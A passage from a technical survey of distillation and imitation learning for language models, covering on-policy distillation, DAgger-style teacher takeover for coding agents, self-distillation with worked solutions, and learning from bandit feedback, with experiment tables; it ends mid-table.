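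*O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness in a common form of on-policy distillation, which applies reverse KL to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. At positions where fewer than 30% of these were also among the student's 16 most likely tokens, training raised the average overlap only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

### When it is DAgger

On-policy distillation is DAgger with probabilities as labels if it uses forward KL on the student's own text and trains on the data from all rounds together. Ordinary DAgger would ask the teacher for one next token and train on it with log loss. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of forward KL is the average of the log-loss gradients for all possible next tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. In the example, a single sampled label would be "so" half the time and "wait" 40% of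 the time, while forward KL uses the whole distribution at once.

In practice, on-policy distillation usually discards each batch after training on it. This is less of a departure than it seems, because taking one gradient step per batch is also a no-regret method when the loss is convex. (Neither version's guarantee covers neural networks.)

Reverse KL, the more common choice, turns the procedure into a kind of reinforcement learning. Each token the student writes receives a reward of $\ln p(a) - \ln q(a)$, which is −0.59 for "so", +0.11 for "thus" and +3.69 for "wait". The student is not given a label for the right token. Many implementations compute this reward only for the token the student wrote, so in the example 90% of samples penalize "so" and only 1% give the large reward for "wait".

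The two usual combinations come from comparing complete outputs. Forward KL between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole answers splits into forward KL at each position of the teacher's text, which is behaviour cloning. Reverse KL over whole answers splits into reverse KL at each position of the student's text. Exactly minimising this second quantity would also credit each token with the rewards of all later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that implementations usually drop these later rewards because they make training very noisy. In the worst case, the variance of the gradient grows with $T^4$ with them and $T^2$ without them. Dropping them means that each token's score depends on the teacher's immediate agreement, not on the cost-to-go.

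Zhao and colleagues also tested the two less common combinations. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long in training and 8,192 in testing.

| Text used in training | Direction | Closest classical method | Accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
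| Teacher's | Forward | Behaviour cloning | 42.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher's | Reverse | Reinforcement learning from recorded data | 43.5% | 7,951 |
| Student's | Forward | DAgger | 46.4% | 2,031 |
| Student's | Reverse | Standard on-policy distillation | 47.4% | 8,189 |

Training on the student's own text mattered more than the direction of the divergence. Its advantage also grew with length, as the theory of compounding errors would predict. Training on the first 128 tokens gave nearly equal accuracy with either source of text, but at 4,096 tokens, training on the student's text gave accuracy 3.55 points higher on average across four tests and two teachers.

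Reverse KL gained about a point here, but the resulting student wrote almost to the length limit on every problem. It was also a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the reverse KL student's accuracy fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning, while a forward KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the two, mostly forward KL, which kept nearly all of the accuracy without the very long outputs. Forward KL is probably the safer default for anyone planning further training.

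Training on the student's text takes more computation because the student must keep generating new answers. The teacher's answers and probabilities can be stored and reused, and in the 128-token setting, training on them reached the same accuracy with substantially less computation.

### When the teacher has to continue the student's work

DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert that performs well from the states the learner reaches. Zu and colleagues tested this assumption on MATH500 with a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher solved 85.8%. The researchers then cut each model's answers off partway and had the other model finish them. The teacher solved fewer problems as the student's part grew longer, while the student solved more as it received more of the teacher's answer.

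*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which each teacher continued a particular student's answers. The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems.

| Share of the student's answer kept | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
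| 75% | 24.8% | 37.7% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| Student working alone | 12.5% | 29.6% |

A student that finishes its own partial answers is just writing complete answers, so it scores the same on average as it does alone. A teacher therefore has to beat the score in the last row. Qwen3-4B's lead over its student shrank from 48.5 points to 9.9, and the other teacher's from 17.1 to 6.9.

Some of this decline may not come from the student's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not have the teachers continue their own partial answers, so we can't separate the effect of a partial answer's length from the effect of its errors. A teacher that fails to finish a problem may also give good guidance on the next token.

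Jiang and colleagues call it prefix failure when the student has taken a wrong path and almost no continuation can reach the right answer without going back. As in the three-token example, the teacher's probabilities then have two peaks, one on tokens that continue smoothly from the mistake and one on tokens such as "wait" that begin a correction. Reverse KL mostly reinforces the first peak, because the student already puts its probability there.

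Even a perfect teacher cannot demonstrate a full correction if it only predicts the next token at each position of the student's fixed text. Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54, so two boxes hold 108 pens". After "54", the teacher's best next token is "wait". At the next position the text ends in "54, so", and the best next token is again "wait". The teacher may predict "wait" at every position, but it never shows that "7 × 8 is 56" should follow.

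DAgger deals with this problem over several rounds. Once the student has learned to write "wait", its next texts include the states that follow "wait", and the teacher can label those too. Reverse KL may make this slow, since it pushes only weakly towards tokens the student hardly ever writes.

Fu and colleagues had isolated three practical problems in March 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a teacher of the same size, scoring only the tokens the student wrote:

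- Most tokens received a penalty, so a small number of rewarded tokens dominated training. Some of these were filler words that did nothing for the quality of the answer.
- The teacher's scores became less reliable late in long answers. When the student fell into a loop, the teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probability, so the loop went unpunished.
- The two models sometimes split the same characters into different tokens. The student could write a marker correctly and still receive a heavy penalty because the teacher would have divided it elsewhere.

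Their main fix compares the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens, not just the token that was written. It raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 41.7. But ignoring the mismatched markers alone raised it to 40.7, so most of the damage in this experiment came from tokenisation. Checking that the teacher and student split text in the same way is therefore a sensible first step.

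### Four remedies for prefix failure

The simplest remedy is to train only on early tokens, before the student has had much chance to go wrong. Zu and colleagues apply the loss to the first 20% of each answer, and the student's agreement with the teacher also rises on the remaining 80%. This worked better than training on the whole answer, while training on only the last 20% worked worse. Their full method also changes the loss, using forward KL where the two models' likely tokens differ most and moving towards reverse KL where they overlap. In an experiment that separated the two changes, the new loss helped more than the restriction to early tokens.

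Stopping after a fixed number of tokens is less reliable. In the same experiments, one such method improved on plain distillation for two pairs of models but did slightly worse for a third. How far the student gets before its first serious mistake probably depends on the length of the problem.

Jiang and colleagues have the teacher read the student's complete answer and write an improved version, on which the student trains with forward KL. In this version, the text after each correction is consistent with it. However, the student no longer trains on the states that its mistakes lead to, so the method moves some way back towards behaviour cloning. Its success depends on the new version staying close to something the student might have written.

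Having the teacher continue the student's answer keeps those states. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes OLIVE, a method in which the student writes the first 4,096 tokens and the teacher writes up to 1,024 more. The student then trains only on the teacher's part, using ordinary log loss. This doesn't require the teacher's token probabilities, so the teacher can be a commercial model that returns only text, and the two models can use different tokenisers. In the example above, the teacher could write "wait" and then the whole correction.

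Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the teacher before distillation. They cut off the student's answers at random points, have the teacher finish them, and reward the teacher for reaching the right answer. Distillation then proceeds as usual, with the teacher supplying probabilities for the student's text.

The table compares each remedy with the plain on-policy distillation in the same paper. The scores are average percentages of problems solved.

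| Remedy | Student | Teacher | Test | Plain distillation | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tokens and new loss | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Seven mathematics sets | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Early tokens and new loss | Qwen3-1.7B | Stronger version of Qwen3-4B | Seven mathematics sets | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 35.8 | 37.9 |
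| Continuing | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Hard puzzles | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Continuing | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Hard puzzles | 21.3 | 23.5 |
| Preparing the teacher | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Five mathematics sets | 31.5 | 35.3 |
| Preparing the teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Five mathematics sets | 30.2 | 33.2 |

All four help, by roughly 2 to 5 points, but we can't rank them from the table because the tests and baselines differ. "Plain distillation" means forward KL for Jiang and colleagues and some form of reverse KL for the others. The advantage over methods without a teacher can also be small. Reinforcement learning from correct answers alone brought Jiang and colleagues' two students to 26.1 and 37.1, within a point of the rewriting method.

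The experiment on preparing the teacher gives the best evidence about the cause of the problem because it includes a control. The control was another copy of Qwen3-4B that received the same amount of reinforcement learning but always started from the beginning of the problem. Its student scored 32.0, hardly better than with the original teacher. The teacher trained on students' partial answers became worse at solving problems alone, falling from 61.0% to 54.4%, but it solved 49.9% instead of 28.9% when it started halfway through a student's answer. Its student scored 35.3. As with SAGE in EZPoints, the model that did worse alone was the better teacher. With the two DeepSeek models, though, the control achieved most of the gain. Its student scored 32.4, compared with 33.2 for the student of the teacher trained on partial answers.

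The choice among the four methods will often depend on access. In the forms tested, only continuing works with text alone. Preparing the teacher requires its weights, an automatic check of answers, and enough computing time to train the larger model. Rewriting requires a second complete answer for each prompt. Training on early tokens requires nothing new, so it is the easiest to try.

A useful check before choosing is to have the teacher finish some of the student's partial answers. If its success rate is hardly above the student's own, plain distillation may achieve little. Zhang and colleagues' two tests fit this pattern. The DeepSeek teacher led its student by 7.5 points from the halfway mark but improved it by only 0.6 points. Qwen3-4B led its student by 16.4 points from there and improved it by 19. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, and the second student was an untuned base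 model with much more room to improve.

### Sharing control of an agent

For a language-model agent, an action is a whole turn, typically some reasoning and a command to do something such as open a file or run a test. The state is the complete history of turns and responses from the environment. An agent that fixes bugs may take dozens of turns, and a weak student can spend all of them in the wrong part of the code. The expert's labels for such an attempt teach the student little about writing and testing a fix.

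One way to avoid this is to let the teacher take some of the turns during training. Turn-level mixing applies DAgger's mixing rate $\beta$ to whole turns. In mid-trajectory takeover, the student acts up to a randomly chosen turn and the teacher takes the remaining turns. Over six turns, mixing might produce the order teacher, student, teacher, teacher, student, teacher, while a takeover might produce three student turns followed by three teacher turns. A takeover has the same roll-in and roll-out as AggreVaTe, but the student learns to copy the teacher's actions rather than predict their cost.

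In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (May 2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues compared both with other training methods. Their teacher, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, labelled every turn, including those the student took. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs from open-source projects. They used 466 of its 500 tasks because the others did not run on their system.

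| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised training on successful teacher demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores are meant for comparing training methods for small models and are far below those of frontier models. They also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which used 293 training tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338.

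For the smaller student, mixing solved about 18 more tasks than on-policy distillation. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so that gap could partly be luck, but this is less likely because the larger student showed a similar gap. The supervised baseline was at some disadvantage because it trained on only the 684 demonstrations that passed all the tests. This does not seem to explain all of mixing's lead over it, because when Li and colleagues matched the number of training examples, mixing reached 26% on a subset of 100 tasks, while supervised training peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%.

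The students' probabilities also suggest that mixing reduced the problem DAgger was meant to solve. Li and colleagues measured the reverse KL from student to teacher on the student's own attempts. With supervised training, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on, whereas with mixing it stayed near 0.10.

The method differs from DAgger more than its name suggests. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. When the student takes a random 40% of turns, it acts five times in a row only about 1% of the time, so training includes few long stretches of its own behaviour. Each round also used only new data. The good results may therefore come more from the teacher keeping attempts on track than from training on states close to those the student reaches alone. Early in training, on-policy distillation, where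 the student takes every turn, scored 13% on the 100-task subset when mixing had already reached 20%. The two methods also used different losses, because mixing trained on the teacher's text and distillation on its probabilities.

### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues introduced a form of takeover in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (December 2025). The student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns. Because the expert finishes the task, the project's tests can check the result, and training keeps only the successes. The tests cannot check a teacher's label for a turn that the student took, because nobody carries out the action the teacher suggested.

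Their larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already learned from 2,000 demonstrations by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the student's score on SWE-bench Verified after further training.

| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
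| The last mixture, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The last mixture, keeping repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

With fewer examples in total, the even mixture of takeovers and demonstrations beat demonstrations alone by 3 points. But poor data can easily cancel the benefit, as the last two rows show. Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed almost all of it, even though all of these attempts had succeeded. Repetitive attempts, in which an agent repeated the same command or read files 20 or more times in a row, made up under 4% of the data but lowered performance by 3.6 points.

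Training on late takeovers may help slightly more than training on early ones. With training sets of equal size, a student trained on takeovers in the first seven turns scored 31.0%, and one trained on takeovers after turn 15 scored 32.6%. The difference is eight tasks and could be chance. It would fit another of Lauffer and colleagues' measurements, in which the student's and expert's histories diverged sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30.

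Comparing the 40.0% here with the 29.8% in Li and colleagues' experiments is not a fair test of takeover against mixing, because the students, teachers and agent software all differ. In both sets of experiments, takeover beat supervised training on demonstrations. Only Li and colleagues' experiments provide evidence that mixing beats takeover.

Lauffer and colleagues collected their takeovers once, before training changed the student. On their puzzle tasks, Wang and colleagues compared this approach with collecting fresh takeovers from the current student. Fresh takeovers led to better scores and less damage to the student's other abilities.

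They also tested OLIVE on five interactive tasks, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student took the first five or ten turns, and the teacher took up to five more.

| Task | Student before training | On-policy distillation | OLIVE | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
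| TextCraft (crafting items) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid) | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA (questions that need searches) | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

On-policy distillation achieved little when the student could barely begin a task, as in ScienceWorld, because almost all the attempts the teacher scored were hopeless. Some other methods that give the teacher a larger role came close to OLIVE on individual tasks, and one slightly beat it on BabyAI.

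In another ScienceWorld experiment, the teacher was GPT-5.4-mini, which supplied only text. Recorded demonstrations worked better than OLIVE for the first two passes through the training tasks, but then stopped helping. OLIVE kept improving and was 13% ahead after five passes. Recorded demonstrations may therefore be the better choice for a short training run.

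## Using the same model, shown the answer, as the expert

Someone training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as the expert, but may well have worked solutions to the training problems, or a test program that reports what went wrong. A model that seldom solves a problem alone can often follow a solution to it. On-policy self-distillation gives the solution to a copy of the model and uses that copy as the expert for the original, which is not shown the solution.

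### What signal each token gets

Training works as in on-policy distillation, except that this copy, the self-teacher, replaces the teacher. The student writes an attempt without seeing the solution, then a gradient step moves its next-token probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

In the earlier pens example, the student wrote "7 × 8 = 54, so two boxes hold 108 pens". Suppose the solution reads "7 × 8 = 56 and 2 × 56 = 112". With made-up probabilities, some of the tokens might score as follows:

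| Token written | Student | Self-teacher | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 54 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| so | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| 108 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| pens | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The actual mistake gets the largest penalty, whereas a single mark for the whole answer would not show where it was. But "108" also gets a penalty, although it follows correctly from 54. The self-teacher was shown the answer, 112, and may give that number a probability of 0.60, while the student gives it 0.01. Training on the full distributions then makes the student more likely to write "112" after "54, so two boxes hold", even though its own working leads to 108.

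Unlike the exact oracles for parsing and edit distance, the self-teacher only predicts how a text would continue when the solution is in its prompt, and its predictions reflect wording and style as well as correctness. An exact oracle would help little here, because if only the final answer counts, a model can nearly always still correct itself, and almost no token rules out a right answer. Training needs an estimate of which tokens make a right answer likely, and the self-teacher's probabilities provide a rough, indirect one.

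### Learning from error messages

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that works even without a written solution. The model attempts each question several times. The self-teacher's prompt for each attempt includes the error message, if that attempt failed, and one of the model's successful attempts, if there is one. In one example, the model wrote a function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The self-teacher's predictions differed from the model's at only a few tokens, where the range needed changing.

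The main comparison is with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on how the attempt's score compares with those of other attempts at the same question. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on biology.

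The content of the prompt mattered a good deal:

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt being scored | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Including the attempt in the prompt biased the self-teacher towards repeating it. With the best prompt, the student finished well above its self-teacher's starting level. This is possible partly because the self-teacher improves along with the student, but it has to change slowly. When it always used the student's latest parameters, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. A frozen self-teacher reached 48.8%, and two slowly changing ones reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

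SDPO also depends on a model that can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family. Blending the two methods' scores helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Learning from worked solutions

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the self-teacher a full worked solution to a mathematics problem. Their method, OPSD, keeps the self-teacher frozen at the starting model. It uses forward KL because reverse KL brought little or no improvement. It also caps how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss. Without the cap, a few stylistic tokens outweighed the mathematical ones, and performance collapsed.

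The table gives average scores on three competitions.

| Model | Untrained | Behaviour cloning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. The "best" columns show the highest score reached during training, which inflates the results of both methods. At a fixed 100 steps, only the smallest model gained much, and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Behaviour cloning on the same solutions made all three models worse, probably because the solutions were terse and the models learned to reason more briefly.

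### How much the solution contributes

Qwen3 models can answer directly or "think" first, writing out long reasoning before the answer. In OPSD's best configuration, the self-teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not, so the self-teacher had two advantages: it could think, and it saw the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, separated these by training some students with a self-teacher that thought but never saw the solution. After 100 training steps, when tested with thinking off, these students scored higher than those whose self-teacher saw the solution. The differences at the three model sizes were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, though the first could be chance. With thinking on, the differences were small and mixed.

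Qiu and Agarwal also tested how well the self-teacher used the solution. On problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times out of 12, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 0% to 58.6%. When it continued from a student's mistake, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 63% to 88.5%. But self-teachers of three sizes, when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. A self-teacher can recover from a mistake without locating it, by starting again from the solution. In most settings, the self-teacher also disagreed with the student about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones.

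Anyone who credits a gain to the solutions should therefore repeat the run without them. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison by showing the self-teacher the full solution, only the final answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem. One of its models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every condition.

### Failed attempts and early forks

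The self-teacher has to continue the student's text, so it can suffer the same prefix failure as stronger teachers. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off the student's attempts at different lengths and had the self-teacher finish them while it could see the solution. As the student's part grew longer, the self-teacher's accuracy fell markedly on attempts that had originally ended in a wrong answer, but stayed level or rose on those that had ended correctly.

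Within successful attempts, position seems to matter in the opposite way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, looked for places in such attempts where the self-teacher was undecided between several next tokens. They forced each of these tokens in turn and let the model finish without seeing the answer. The alternatives still led to the right answer at 271 places, but usually did not at eight, which were therefore counted as unreliable. These eight were mostly near the beginning. With adjustment for differences between problems, an unreliable place came earlier than a reliable one in about 83% of comparisons. That figure is rough because there were only eight unreliable places (the 95% interval runs from 66% to 95%). The self-teacher's uncertainty was barely better than chance at distinguishing unreliable places from reliable ones.

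The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. In the first test, the model finishing the text can read the solution, so its difficulty probably comes from the errors that have built up in a failed attempt. In the second, the model has to finish without the solution, and an early fork gives it more chances to make mistakes.

If guidance is worst on failed attempts, training only on hard problems should be risky. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?* with 904 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved at most three quarters of the time. In their main experiments, the teacher was a separate 4-billion-parameter model that did not see the solutions. The KL divergence between student and teacher kept falling during training, but accuracy on held-out competition problems also fell in all eight configurations they counted. The same training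 code raised a weaker model's score on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

Directly training the student to imitate reference solutions lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points, and an OPSD-style run lowered it from 26.7% to 13.3%. However, placing a solution in the untrained student's prompt raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on problems it did not always solve.

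The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The main test had only 30 problems, and the drop after OPSD-style training was four of them, which could be chance. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −20, −6.7 and 0 points. The two tests with reference solutions were each run once and trained only a small add-on, with the model's own weights frozen, so they are weak evidence about full self-distillation.

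### Imitating an expert that sees more

Even an expert that never makes a mistake can be the wrong one to imitate. Suppose a prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and a sign around the corner shows which. Opening the wrong door costs 10, and walking to the sign costs 1. The expert already knows where the prize is, so it goes straight there. The learner can't tell the two states apart, and the best it can do as an imitator is to average the expert's actions over the states $s$ that fit its observation $o$:

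$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The learner therefore opens each door half the time, at an average cost of 5. Reading the sign first would cost only 1, but the expert never does this, so asking it more questions will not teach the learner to do it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the learner wanders left and right at random until it is close enough to see a corner. According to *RAIL* (2026), a learner can match the expert exactly if the expert's action depends only on what the learner can see. Coaching, described earlier, makes an oracle's labels easier to imitate, but those labels would still not include reading the sign.

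In some cases the learner gains nothing from a perfect expert. In an example from *PAST* (2026), an answer is a string of bits and counts as correct if all the bits are equal. The student writes bits at random, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The self-teacher has seen the student's whole attempt and writes the attempt's last bit at every position, which always succeeds. But the student doesn't know the last bit while it is writing, so averaged over attempts, the target at each position is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which is what the student already does.

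For a language model, the equivalent of reading the sign is checking a calculation or trying a second method. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes this behaviour. On 100 hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model working alone wrote 13,054 tokens on average, including about 183 words such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution in view, it wrote 1,873 tokens and about nine such words. They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when the training answers were written without the solution, and to 20.2% when they were written with it.

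On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also cut the AIME score, by about 40%. The score fell less when the solution left out its long reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, concludes that, in general, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. It also finds that a hint that harms thinking models can help models trained only to follow instructions.

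In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO made answers much shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues argue that short, confident reasoning works when the questions resemble those in training, while varied or unfamiliar problems require expressing doubt and trying again. A test on familiar questions can therefore miss the harm.

### Weighting, cutting and gating

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues give early tokens less weight. The weight rises from about 0.29 at the start of an attempt to 1 at the end. For the three models tested, this raised the average score on four mathematics tests by only 0.35 to 0.5 points.

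Wang and colleagues instead train the student differently depending on whether the attempt succeeded. If the answer is right, the student trains on the whole attempt with forward KL. If it is wrong, the student trains on only the first 100 tokens, with reverse KL, which penalises the student's overconfident tokens more heavily. They chose 100 tokens because that was the last point where the self-teacher was, on average, at least as certain about failed attempts as about successful ones. Results got worse when they cut every attempt, cut none, or swapped the two divergences.

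Their comparison also includes a test of programming, a skill that the mathematics training did not cover:

| Method | Mathematics: 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Programming: 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.1 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 32.8 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| OPSD | 42.3 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 18.9 | 49.2 | 45.5 |
| Weighting by position | 43.3 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 17.7 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Gating by outcome | 44.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 24.6 | 54.1 | 52.5 |

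Gating by outcome adds 2 to 3 points to OPSD in mathematics and avoids much of the damage to programming. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model gains 3.8 points in mathematics and loses 6.2 in programming, so models trained with these methods need testing on skills the training data doesn't cover.

In a stricter form of gating, the outcome determines the direction of every update. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proposes RLSD, which, like GRPO, raises the probability of the tokens the student wrote if its answer is correct and lowers it if the answer is wrong. The self-teacher only adjusts the size of each change, within a cap. In the pens example the answer is wrong, so every token gets a penalty, but the penalties for "54", "so" and "108" might each be 20% larger than the one for "7". Because the update covers only tokens the student wrote, the self-teacher can no longer push the student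 to write "112", but it also can't direct the student to "56".

*CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO left models scoring below their untrained level on four of five benchmarks, which supports the case for such a change.

Another repair, Purified OPSD, changes the target by discounting whatever part of the self-teacher's signal comes from the solution alone and staying close to what the untrained model would predict without the solution. Qiu and Agarwal compared it with ordinary OPSD when student and self-teacher were both in thinking mode. After 100 steps, models trained with OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting level, while those trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. In this setting, a self-teacher without the solution would be identical to the student at the start and could teach it nothing, so these small gains are evidence that a solution can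 sometimes help.

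## Learning from a score for the finished output

Self-distillation needs something to show the self-teacher, such as a solution or an error message, but often the only feedback is a number. A reader rates a translation, or a visitor clicks on a web page or leaves, and nobody explains what would have been better. A number like this carries little information. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 45 possible tags, the correct tags contain up to 110 bits of information. The number of wrong tags has only 21 possible values, so it contains at most 4.4 bits, and it doesn't show which words are wrong.

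The learner therefore has to work out which of its decisions caused the loss. It also has to try actions other than the one it currently rates best, because it observes the loss only for the actions it takes.

### Changing one decision at random

LOLS compares actions by finishing the same output in many different ways, but a website can show each visitor only one page. Chang and colleagues adapt LOLS to this situation, which they call the structured contextual bandit. (The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. A gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays.) For most inputs, the algorithm picks one of the policies learned so far at random, uses its output and learns nothing from the result. With probability $\epsilon$ it explores instead:

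1. Pick a random position and let the current learner make the decisions before it.
2. Take a random action there.
3. Let a single policy finish the output. This is the reference with probability $\beta$ and the learner otherwise.
4. Observe the loss. Record $K$ times this loss as the cost of the action tried, where $K$ is the number of available actions, and record 0 for all the others.
5. Update the learner with this one example.

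Suppose a page can show a news item in three sizes, and the large size leads to a loss of 0.4. The algorithm tries "large" a third of the time and then records a cost of $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ for it. Otherwise it records 0. The average is $(1.2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.4$, which is correct, but no single record is close to it. The variance is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.57, which is larger than the loss itself. With $K$ equally likely actions, the variance for a loss $\ell$ is $(K-1)\ell^2$. With 45 actions and the same loss, the recorded cost is either 18 or 0.

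If the other two sizes have losses of 0.5 and 0.6, "large" is the best choice. Yet whenever the algorithm tries "large", it records an estimated loss of 1.2 for that size and 0 for the others, which makes "large" look like the worst. It takes about 490 trials for the standard error of the estimated difference between the two best sizes to fall to half the true difference, and about 7,400 trials with 45 actions instead of three.

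Chang and colleagues prove a guarantee for $N$ inputs with $T$ decisions each and losses between 0 and 1. The average regret is of order

$$(KT)^{2/3}\sqrt[3]{\frac{\log(N|\Pi|)}{N}} + T\delta_{\text{class}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible policies and $\delta_{\text{class}}$ is whatever remains of LOLS's training error after unlimited training. The cube root comes from a trade-off. Exploring costs at most $\epsilon$ per input, while the policy learned from the $\epsilon N$ explored inputs has an error of order $KT/\sqrt{\epsilon N}$. The two are equal when $\epsilon$ is about $(KT)^{2/3}/N^{1/3}$. For 20-word sentences and 45 tags, the first term falls below 0.1 only after roughly 800 million sentences, if we ignore constants and the logarithm.

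Correct outputs aren't available in this setting, so the reference policy is usually the system already in use. It completes some of the explored outputs. Its loss is also part of the benchmark, combined with the loss of the best one-step deviations from the learner's own policy.

Chang and colleagues did not test this algorithm, but Sharaf and Daumé III (2017) did in *Structured Prediction via Learning to Search under Bandit Feedback*, with discouraging results. For tagging and parsing, they pretrained a policy on tweets and then let it learn from simulated scores on 42,000 sentences of newspaper text. A third task was to mark noun phrases. The table gives accuracy for tagging and parsing and an F-score for noun phrases, each averaged over the whole run, including exploration.

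| Method | Feedback | Tagging | Parsing | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
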